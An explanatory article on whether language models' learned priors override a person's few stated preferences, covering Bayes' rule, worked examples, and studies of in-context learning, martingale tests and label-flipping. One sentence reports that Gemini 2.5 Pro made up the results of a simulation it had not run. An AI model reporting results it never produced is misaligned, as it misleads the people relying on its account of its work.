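# Whether a language model's priors override sparse human preferences during value elicitation

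## Preferences, priors and Bayes' rule

A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Most such models then go through post-training, in which they learn to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. People use the finished models to get advice, to have things chosen for them and to guess what someone else would want. All of these uses depend on what a particular person values, and the model usually has little information about that. Value elicitation is the task of finding out what a person values from a limited number of their answers, choices or comparisons. These leave gaps, which the model fills with expectations it formed in training.

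A problem arises when those expectations conflict with the person's answers. For example, a viewer who wants help choosing films shows a model three pairs of film descriptions. In each pair, only one description gives away the ending, and she marks that one as the one she would rather read. She then asks for a description of a fourth film. Her three choices suggest that it should include the ending, but decades of reviews and spoiler warnings in the training text suggest that it should not.

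The model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. Her judgments are in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model uses them as it continues that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. The system *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) works this way for one evaluator at a time. The prompt contains that person's earlier verdicts on pairs of responses, sometimes with their later explanations or a record of how they used the interface, and the model predicts whether they will prefer response A, response B or neither.

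A model's priors about what people prefer come from two sources. The training text records what many people have said they like, with some groups represented far more often than others. Post-training adds the pooled ratings of people who compared answers for the developer. Gârbacea (2026), in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this pooling trains a model for an "average user" who matches no real person particularly well. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model that learns from the average will favour directness, which doesn't suit the 40%. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show how a preference held by a large minority could almost disappear from a model's behaviour.

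Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test in which the model itself elicited the preferences. They wanted to address the ambiguity left by a few examples. Someone who enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and a few articles they liked will not show whether they also want tennis satire. The 388 participants each worked in one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. Some were questioned for up to five minutes by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which, depending on the condition, asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in the article domain, labelled ready-made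 examples. Afterwards both the person and GPT-4 judged a set of new cases, with GPT-4 giving the probability that the person would say yes.

Li and colleagues compared the results with a no-answers baseline, which is what GPT-4 predicted before seeing any of the person's answers. Questioning by the model improved on this baseline in all three domains, though for email addresses only questions about invented borderline cases gave a statistically significant gain. In six of ten comparisons, questioning also did better than the paragraphs people wrote themselves.

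They also point out that elicitation helps only where people differ. If everyone agreed, a model could do as well as possible by relying on its prior and ignoring the answers. In their data the average uncertainty per question was 0.77 bits, about the same as for a question that splits people 77 to 23. This left room to personalise, but on many questions guessing the majority view would already have been right for most people. An average gain over the baseline therefore doesn't show how well the model served participants with unusual views. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, so the size of the gain is no guide to the systems of late 2026.

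### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should three judgments move a prediction? The standard answer comes from Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives several equivalent versions, and the one in terms of odds is the easiest to use by hand. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

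posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a model gives to each possible preference before it sees any of the person's answers. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an answer is under one possible preference than under another. The posterior is the probability that the model gives to each possible preference after it sees the answers. For a language model, these terms describe behaviour and don't require that the network store explicit probabilities. The no-answers baseline shows what the prior is in practice.

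Suppose that 2% of viewers like to know the ending in advance, and that they pick the description that reveals it 80% of the time. Everyone else picks that description 40% of the time, perhaps because it is better written. One such choice has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2. The prior odds that a viewer likes to know the ending are 1 to 49. Three such choices multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, giving 8 to 49, a probability of 8/57, or about 14%. Five choices raise the probability to about 40%. It takes a sixth to make it more likely than not that the viewer likes to know the ending, with odds of 64 to 49 and a probability of about 57%.

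Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, uses the base-2 logarithm of the odds, which makes it quicker to count the judgments needed. On this scale, each piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. Odds of 1 to 49 are about 5.6 bits below even, so it takes six such judgments to bring them above even.

The ratios can be multiplied only if the judgments are independent once the preference is fixed. If one gifted writer produced all three revealing descriptions, the three choices may reflect the quality of the writing, and their combined ratio is then less than 8. So when a model seems slow to update, it is sometimes correctly discounting repeated evidence.

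### Four reasons why the prior can win

After three judgments, a model that correctly weighs them against its prior still leaves the ending out, and so does a model that ignores her. The same output can therefore have different explanations, and there are four to distinguish.

The benign explanation is that the prior is accurate and there is little data. If 2% of viewers like to know the ending, then 14% is the correct probability that this viewer does after three choices, and the default description is the best guess.

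A model's prior can also be more extreme than the population warrants. Suppose the true share is 2% but the model's prior is 0.1%, as might happen if people with the preference rarely write about it, or if post-training rewarded the majority's taste every time. The prior odds are then 1 to 999, almost ten bits below even. If each judgment has a likelihood ratio of 2, passing 50% takes ten judgments instead of the six needed when starting from the true share. The gap is larger for Gârbacea's imaginary raters. A preference that 40% of people hold should need one such judgment to pass 50%, but it needs six if training reduces that 40% to 2% in the model's prior.

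Alternatively, the prior may be fine, but the model may give the evidence too little weight. A model that gives each judgment half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale treats a ratio of 2 like a ratio of 1.4, so it needs twelve judgments. How much real models discount examples is an empirical question. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found more coherent updating in larger and more capable models. Models can also overreact to evidence, and *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes one that overreacted to contrary advice.

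The table gives the probability of the viewer's true preference after a number of consistent judgments, each with a true likelihood ratio of 2.

| | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prior, full weight | 2% | 14% | 57% | 95% | 99% |
| Overconfident prior, full weight | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 51% | 80% |
| Accurate prior, half weight | 2% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| Preference not considered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

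The bottom row gives the remaining explanation, that the true preference is not among the possibilities being considered. Its prior probability is then zero, and evidence cannot raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. The probability goes instead to whichever of the possibilities considered fits the evidence least badly.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner keeps pushing its arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance from the table. A standard Bayesian learner takes each push as evidence about which item on its list is correct, without testing whether any of them is. To address this, Bobu and colleagues also estimate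 a number for how closely the person's actions fit each preference, ranging from zero, where the actions are effectively random, to high values, where the person almost always acts on the preference. If this number is low for every preference on the list, the list itself is probably wrong.

They acknowledge that the remedy has limits. A person may want something that isn't on the list, while each of their actions still looks like a slightly noisy version of something that is. This happens more often as the list gets richer, and only much more input from the person can expose the mismatch. That is a problem for language models, because the range of preferences they can consider is enormous. A language model also rarely rules out a preference completely, but a prior of one in a million has almost the same effect when the person has supplied only five judgments. If each judgment doubles the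 odds of that preference, it takes about twenty to reach even odds.

Here, a prior overrides a person's preferences when the prediction stays with the prior even though the person's answers, correctly weighed, should have changed it. An accurate prior facing three judgments does not override them. The overconfident prior overrides the viewer's preference from her sixth judgment, when the correct probability is 57% and the model's is 6%, until her tenth. Underweighted evidence has the same effect between the sixth judgment and the twelfth. If the model does not consider a preference, the override never ends. An unchanged prediction therefore proves little by itself, and separating the explanations requires knowing something about the population and varying the number of answers.

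### What an accurate prior is good for

The prior is useful evidence about what a viewer wants, not mere prejudice. If 1,000 viewers all make the three choices, about 10 of the 20 who like to know the ending will pick the revealing description every time, as will about 63 of the 980 who do not, by chance. A model that switched after three consistent choices would therefore please about 10 viewers and spoil the film for about 63.

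People also answer carelessly, or answer a slightly different question from the one they will later face. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. In that domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than without them, which may be noise but may also reflect rules like this one. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people's rankings of news article features by importance predicted their actual choices poorly. A model that treated every stated preference as accurate would reproduce all of these errors. A good prior limits the effect of many of them, because one odd answer from an otherwise ordinary person hardly shifts the odds.

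The drawback of this protection is that the prior, though right on average across the 73 viewers who made three revealing choices, is wrong for the same 10 every time. Bayes' rule does not determine whether that is fair, or what to do with a probability of 14%. That figure is seven times the starting probability, so the model's estimate has changed in response to the viewer's choices even though its best guess is the same. Because a viewer cannot unsee an ending and one more question takes only a few seconds, the sensible response to 14% here is to ask.

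### Why no elicitation is free of a prior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot avoid this problem by starting with no expectations and following only the evidence of what people do. They model a person as two parts. A reward function scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. A planner turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

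Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knows exactly how a person acts in every situation cannot infer her reward function from behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. The viewer's choices are consistent with her liking to know endings and picking what she likes. They are equally consistent with her hating to know endings and always picking what she hates, or with her wanting nothing and choosing by habit. More behavioural data cannot help, because the observer already has all of it.

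Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest account, cannot establish what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an account. Suppose we start with the sensible account of a person and reverse both halves, so that every want becomes its opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what it receives. The behaviour is identical and the program is only a few characters longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Worse, the empty account, in which the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, is close to the shortest available.

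The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A sensible account must specify how strong each human bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language in which to measure length, and there is no agreed definition of one. The basic theorem, which is the result that matters for elicitation, doesn't depend on the conjecture or on the choice of language.

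In their view, the missing piece is a set of "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. People plainly have them, since they infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. In terms of Bayes' rule, the theorem applies to the likelihood ratio as much as to the prior. The ratio of 2 in the film example came from the assumption that people who like to know endings tend to pick descriptions that reveal them, not from the viewer's choices.

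*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that the complexity of human values can be reduced because many of them serve as means to others. People value a flu vaccination, for example, for the sake of something else. A system that understands such links can infer values it has never observed, including attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened. If that is right, a few answers can reveal much more about people's values than the pessimists suppose. But the inference assumes that people pursue sensible means to their ends, which is just the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

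Practical methods assume in advance how preferences lead to choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together from choices in a repeated game. It can do this because it specifies beforehand what forms errors can take, including occasional lapses, a habit of repeating the last move and a failure to plan ahead. Handa and colleagues assume that the better an article matches a reader's tastes, the more likely the reader is to choose it, and they take their starting prior from GPT-4's ranking of which features matter. Assumptions like theirs handle random errors, but they handle systematic errors poorly because a learner will mistake those for preferences.

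Even the choice of questions depends on prior assumptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons. Somebody has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, one would ask about honesty when it conflicts with kindness, or about promises under pressure, and nobody would think of those questions without already having the concept of integrity. When a language model picks the questions, its expectations determine which ones it asks. One participant in the study by Handa and colleagues complained that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

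It is reasonable to require that a model's prior be roughly accurate, that it give some probability to unusual preferences, and that the model update on a person's answers as much as Bayes' rule requires. Requiring the model to drop its prior and use only the answers makes no sense.

### Minority and idiosyncratic preferences

People can be unusual in two ways, and which one applies determines how much a model can learn from a few answers. One is to hold a minority preference, which few people share but which fits a known pattern, such as liking to know the ending before watching a film. Viewers who share this preference have written about it, argued for it and explained what else they like, so the training text probably describes them fairly well. Once a viewer's choices have identified the pattern, the model can predict a good deal that she never mentioned, perhaps that she reads the last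 page of a novel first.

An idiosyncratic preference, or combination of preferences, matches no common pattern. Suppose the viewer wants endings revealed for films longer than two hours and hidden for shorter ones, except for films by one director. The model has to learn every part of this rule from her answers, and the common patterns it already knows mislead it. Three choices about long films look like an ordinary taste for spoilers, and a model that infers this will also reveal the endings of short films she wanted hidden. It may then treat her later answers about short films as mistakes.

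Unusual combinations of preferences are common, even when each preference is ordinary on its own. Gârbacea notes that a user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once, and so get a model that is wrong on all three. If 40% of people were in the minority on each trait and the traits were unrelated, about 6% would be in the minority on all three. With ten such traits, the figure falls to roughly one person in 10,000. A model that predicts each trait separately can serve these users well, but one that predicts a preference for long answers from a preference for formal ones will get the second trait wrong even when it has the first right.

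More answers will usually correct a model's estimate of a person with a minority preference, even if its prior is overconfident, but when the preference is idiosyncratic they may only raise the probability the model assigns to the nearest familiar type. An experiment that checks whether a model can imitate known groups therefore tests the easier case, minority preferences.

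## Whether in-context learning follows Bayes' rule

Whether more answers can teach a model an idiosyncratic preference depends on how the model uses examples. It may use them only to pick out one of the patterns in its training data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a mathematical theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

### Picking out a concept from training

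Xie and colleagues start from a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. Their explanation is that ordinary documents already call for this kind of inference. A short biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, and a model can predict the later sentences well only by working out from the earlier ones what sort of text it is. They use the word "concept" for the hidden property that the sentences of a document share. When a prompt strings examples together, the model infers what the examples share in the same way:

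p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

That is, the model makes a prediction under each concept and averages the predictions, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the concept's prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept. The prior reflects how common the concept is in the training text. Each further example tends to raise the odds of the right concept relative to the others, and after enough examples it has almost all the weight. A taste for knowing endings would be a concept with a low prior.

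The proof is harder than this sketch because prompts don't resemble training text. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable and add noise to the comparison. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that for every rival concept θ

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums, over the tokens (words or parts of words) in an example, how far the predictions of the right concept θ* differ from the rival's. The right side bounds the distortion at the start of each example and at the separator before it. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because the inputs, like the answers, carry evidence about the concept.

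The theory assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process in which the concept determines the transition probabilities. Several technical assumptions limit the effect of the separators and rule out prompts with zero probability. The important assumption for preferences is that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts in the training text. A minority preference satisfies this assumption, but an idiosyncratic one may not, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

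Xie and colleagues also tested the case the theorem leaves out. They trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, that they generated from five concepts. Some networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and others were LSTMs, an older design. Given prompts with up to 64 examples, both kinds became more accurate as the examples grew longer or more numerous. When the examples came from five concepts that were absent from training, the transformer they tested did not learn the task. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, an early sign that these networks only approximate the inference in the theory.

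### How varied the training tasks need to be

Five concepts is very few, which might explain the failure on new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. An example is eight random numbers and their weighted sum, plus noise, and a small transformer has to predict the sum for new numbers after seeing up to 16 examples. They trained it on a fixed set of M weight lists, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, then tested it on those lists and on new ones from the same distribution.

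With tasks this simple, Raventós and colleagues could calculate what two ideal Bayesian learners would predict. The narrow learner has a prior that covers only the M training lists, all equally likely. Its estimate of the weights is an average of those lists,

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of list i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. A list that fits badly gets almost no weight, but the learner can never settle on anything outside the blends of lists it knows. The broad learner has a prior that covers every possible list. Its predictions are those of ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero.

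When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow learner, with excellent predictions on familiar tasks and poor ones on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the broad learner. Further training on the same tasks made it more like the narrow learner until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, above which further training made it more like the broad learner, even though the narrow learner would have scored better on the training objective. The paper's title uses the word "non-Bayesian" because the transformer departs from the prior that its training data imply, though it still predicts much as a Bayesian with a wider prior would.

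If preferences worked like these tasks, the variety of training data would matter more for unusual people than the amount. A model trained below the threshold would treat the viewer who wants endings revealed only for long films as a blend of familiar types, while one trained above it could learn her rule. Raventós and colleagues tested something similar with weight lists halfway between two training lists. After training on 32 tasks, the transformer did no better on these lists than the narrow learner, but after training on 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, so more complicated tastes might not require an impossible variety of training data.

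However, these regression results may not carry over to human values. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so we can't tell which side of such a threshold a language model is on. The threshold also moved with the size of the transformer and how it was trained. More importantly, the regression weights in each task were unrelated to each other, so training did not teach the transformer to infer one weight from another, as a language model may infer one human taste from another. The experiments also had no equivalent of post-training, which could narrow a prior that varied text had made broad.

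Even a broad prior determines the estimate where the data provide no evidence. When a task has eight weights, three examples give ridge regression evidence about only three directions in the space of possible weights. Along the other five, its estimate stays at zero, the prior mean. Similarly, a model that can learn an idiosyncratic preference still needs enough answers to learn it from.

### The martingale test

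Both of these accounts compare a model with a Bayesian whose prior is known. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that would work whatever the prior. They used the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the current estimate must equal the average of the possible next estimates, weighted by their chances, because an observer who expected the estimate to rise should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. For example, after the film viewer's three choices, the probability that she likes to know endings is 14.0%. On the assumptions of that example, there is a 45.6% chance that her next choice will again be the revealing description, which would raise the figure to 24.6%, and a 54.4% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 5.2%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is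 14.0%.

For a language model, the test is to let it make up further data that continue its examples, add these to the prompt and look at its predictions again. A single run may shift them, but the average over many runs should not, because the model's own inventions contain no new information about the world. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

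so the prediction for the next observation is the same as the prediction for one much further ahead. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest before deciding whether to stop early. If the predictions drift as the model fills in patients, the forecast for a patient depends on whether the model fills in that patient first or last, although the order means nothing. Whenever the order of the data carries no information, a predictor without the martingale property can't be Bayesian under any prior.

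Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used flips of a coin with a fixed bias, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short text records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when generating 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Departures from that range became frequent when the models generated 100 more. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly even over a short run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed on the patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but acknowledge that their data sets are small and artificial.

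*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies the same criticism to models that stand in for human subjects in social science. But the martingale test is poorly suited to detecting an override. A model passes it perfectly if it ignores every answer, because its predictions never change, or if it has a wildly overconfident prior but updates correctly. A model that gives each judgment half its proper weight would fail only slightly. In the film example, one invented choice would move its average prediction for the choice after that from 45.6% to 45.3%. A side result in the same paper is more relevant to sparse answers. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few coin flips, and as the flips accumulated, its uncertainty and Llama 2 7B's shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

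*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the idea to a model that reasons at length or consults outside evidence. It measures how well the model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief. For a Bayesian, the starting belief should not predict the change at all. If beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, the score is positive, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. This comes closer to the problem of priors that override evidence too easily, but it has the same limitation, because a model whose beliefs never changed would score zero.

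### Replies and newer tests

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesians and measure how far their predictions fall short. An exact Bayesian gives the same prediction whatever the order of the examples, while a transformer's prediction often changes with the order. Their measure is the extra surprisal, in bits, of the next observation under the model compared with an ideal Bayesian. After 256 binary symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. With four possible symbols, the gaps were about twice as large. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian's than to those of a learner that copies the frequencies it has observed, and the difference was greatest when there were few examples.

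These losses are small, but the tasks contain no conflict between prior and evidence. The ideal Bayesian starts without a strong expectation about any symbol, so a good result shows that a model can track how often each symbol appears, but not that it can give up a strong expectation. The 256 observations are also not sparse, and loss can be higher with less data. When Qwen2.5 7B had to continue pairs of numbers, its loss was 0.131 bits after 100 pairs and 0.388 bits after 25.

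Other evidence also suggests that failing the martingale test need not mean much by itself. *Position* (2025), which argues for training networks specifically to make Bayesian predictions, found that even those networks tend to become slightly more certain over the first few self-generated steps and then stabilise. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in ordinary language models answering multiple-choice questions. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a single question many times, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

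A stable belief can still be wrong. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the long sequence without the five starting answers. They note that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct. A model that held a stable stereotype would therefore also satisfy the martingale property.

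In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used more recent models and let some of them reason, or write out intermediate steps, before answering. In one of their two tasks, the model must identify which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belongs to, using up to six experiments. The prompt states the prior and all the rules of probability that govern the experiments, so the correct posterior can be calculated. The other task is a game of Twenty Questions about animals. In this task, the researchers check whether the model's probabilities after several answers agree with its own judgments of how likely each answer would be for each animal.

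Without reasoning, all five open-weight models (Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 35B) did badly on both tasks. They gave the truth a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning, which three of the five support, closed most of the gap. On the protein task, their answers came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified the class as successfully as the Bayesian. In Twenty Questions, that model stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten answers. On a harder protein task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but made up the results of a simulation it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it execute code, it ran the simulation and matched the Bayesian.

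So some failures to update are calculation errors, which reasoning can fix without fine-tuning the model to imitate a Bayesian. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in the protein task, and in Twenty Questions their procedure treated all the candidate animals as equally likely at first. Someone who asks for a film recommendation supplies neither a prior nor a likelihood ratio, so a model that calculates perfectly can still start from an overconfident prior.

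They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% and at least 95% on a review site. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemma's answers did so in one scenario out of 30. A model's prior is normally measured in a separate conversation, without the person's answers, so the difference between that baseline and a later prediction may be partly due to this inconsistency rather than to the person's answers.

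### How many answers it takes

A model can depart from exact Bayesian inference and still update in a regular way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how many examples it takes to move a model away from its default. They consider two possibilities: the concept c that the examples illustrate, and c′, which stands for everything else. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

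log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b. Bigelow and colleagues derive the second by assuming that a concept loses a fixed amount of log probability for every example that contradicts it. If all N examples agree with c, only c′ loses log probability, and the loss is proportional to N. The second term therefore grows linearly with N, as the evidence did for the film viewer, whose every judgment doubled the odds.

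In practice, later examples have less effect on language models than earlier ones. Previous studies found that a model's avoidable surprise at the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding this up over N examples gives evidence of approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). If α is zero, the evidence grows in a straight line again, and the larger α is, the more the curve flattens.

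The remaining term comes from activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. If the model represents a concept as a direction among these numbers, then a push of strength m along that direction should shift the log odds by a fixed amount a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The complete formula is

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

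In this formula, steering works like a change of prior while examples work like evidence. Converting log odds into probabilities produces an S-shaped curve, which is why a model can appear unmoved by many examples and then switch over the course of a few. The switch comes where the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 examples answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. For each persona they fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α, then predicted the model's behaviour at held-out steering strengths. Predicted and actual behaviour had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and predicted and observed crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula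 was about as accurate on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, the last of which switched after only a few examples. It was somewhat less accurate, with a correlation of 0.87, on traits the model already tended to show.

The high correlation shows that the curve has the right shape. It is weaker evidence that the models follow Bayes' rule, because an α above zero departs from the simple version of the rule, and the value of α comes from fitting the behaviour. The held-out data also involved the same personas at other steering strengths, so the formula can't predict how strong a model's prior against a new preference will be. The formula describes averages over 100 random sets of examples better than individual cases. Almost all the concepts were binary, every example agreed with the persona, and the personas were recognisable types, so this was a test of something like a minority preference.

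For the film viewer, m is zero because there is no steering. The prior log odds b are ln(1/49), and γ is ln 2 because her first judgment doubles the odds. If α is zero, N* is 5.6, so the model's probability that she likes to know endings passes 50% at the sixth judgment, as before. If α is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, N* is 5.6 squared, or about 31.5, so it takes 32 judgments. After six, the model would put the probability at 10%, when the correct figure is 57%. The second judgment would add 0.41 bits of evidence and the thirty-second only 0.09.

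The table shows how many consistent judgments it takes to pass 50% from different priors, again with γ at ln 2.

| Model's prior for the true preference | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2% | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 22 | 100 |

Discounting later answers therefore doesn't slow a model in learning a common preference, but the delay grows rapidly as the preference becomes rarer in the model's prior. An overconfident prior and underweighted evidence make each other's effects worse. If 2% of people hold a preference and the model puts the share at 0.1%, that error adds four judgments to the number the model needs when α is zero and 68 when α is 0.5. A fitted α doesn't distinguish a failure to learn from proper discounting of overlapping answers, so an experimenter has to know how independent the answers were.

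## Experiments that change the labels: recognising a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model then labels another review correctly. It may have inferred the rule from the reviews and their labels, which researchers call task learning. Or it may have used the examples only to identify the task as sentiment classification, which it could already do, and then answered from its prior. Researchers call this task recognition. Both processes give the same answer, so researchers distinguish them by changing only the labels.

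Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 data sets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

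Scores fell further with other changes. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself, and replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points for most models. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what sort of text comes in, which answers are allowed and how to lay them out. A model that used the film viewer's three choices in this way would learn that it has to pick film descriptions, and would then pick the ones most people like.

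Random labels are a weak test of override, however. When a coin flip decides between two labels, about half the examples fit the ordinary rule and half fit its reverse, so the evidence favours neither and a model that follows Bayes' rule should keep its prior. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, and those results are harder to explain this way. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. A smaller model with extra training in using examples kept at least 92% of that benefit on both. But where a question has several possible answers, a wrong label doesn't point to any particular alternative rule, so even this test gave the models little to learn.

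### Random, abstract and correct labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They define recognition as the case where the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new input, y is its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the example inputs and labels. The model uses the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, but the pairing between them does not help it predict y. Pan and colleagues compared three conditions.

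| Condition | Labels on the example reviews | Ability it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", always with the same meaning within a prompt | Learning |
| Correct | "positive" or "negative", as the review deserves | Both |

In the abstract condition, they also removed any wording that would reveal the task. They randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt because models associated even "0" with negative reviews.

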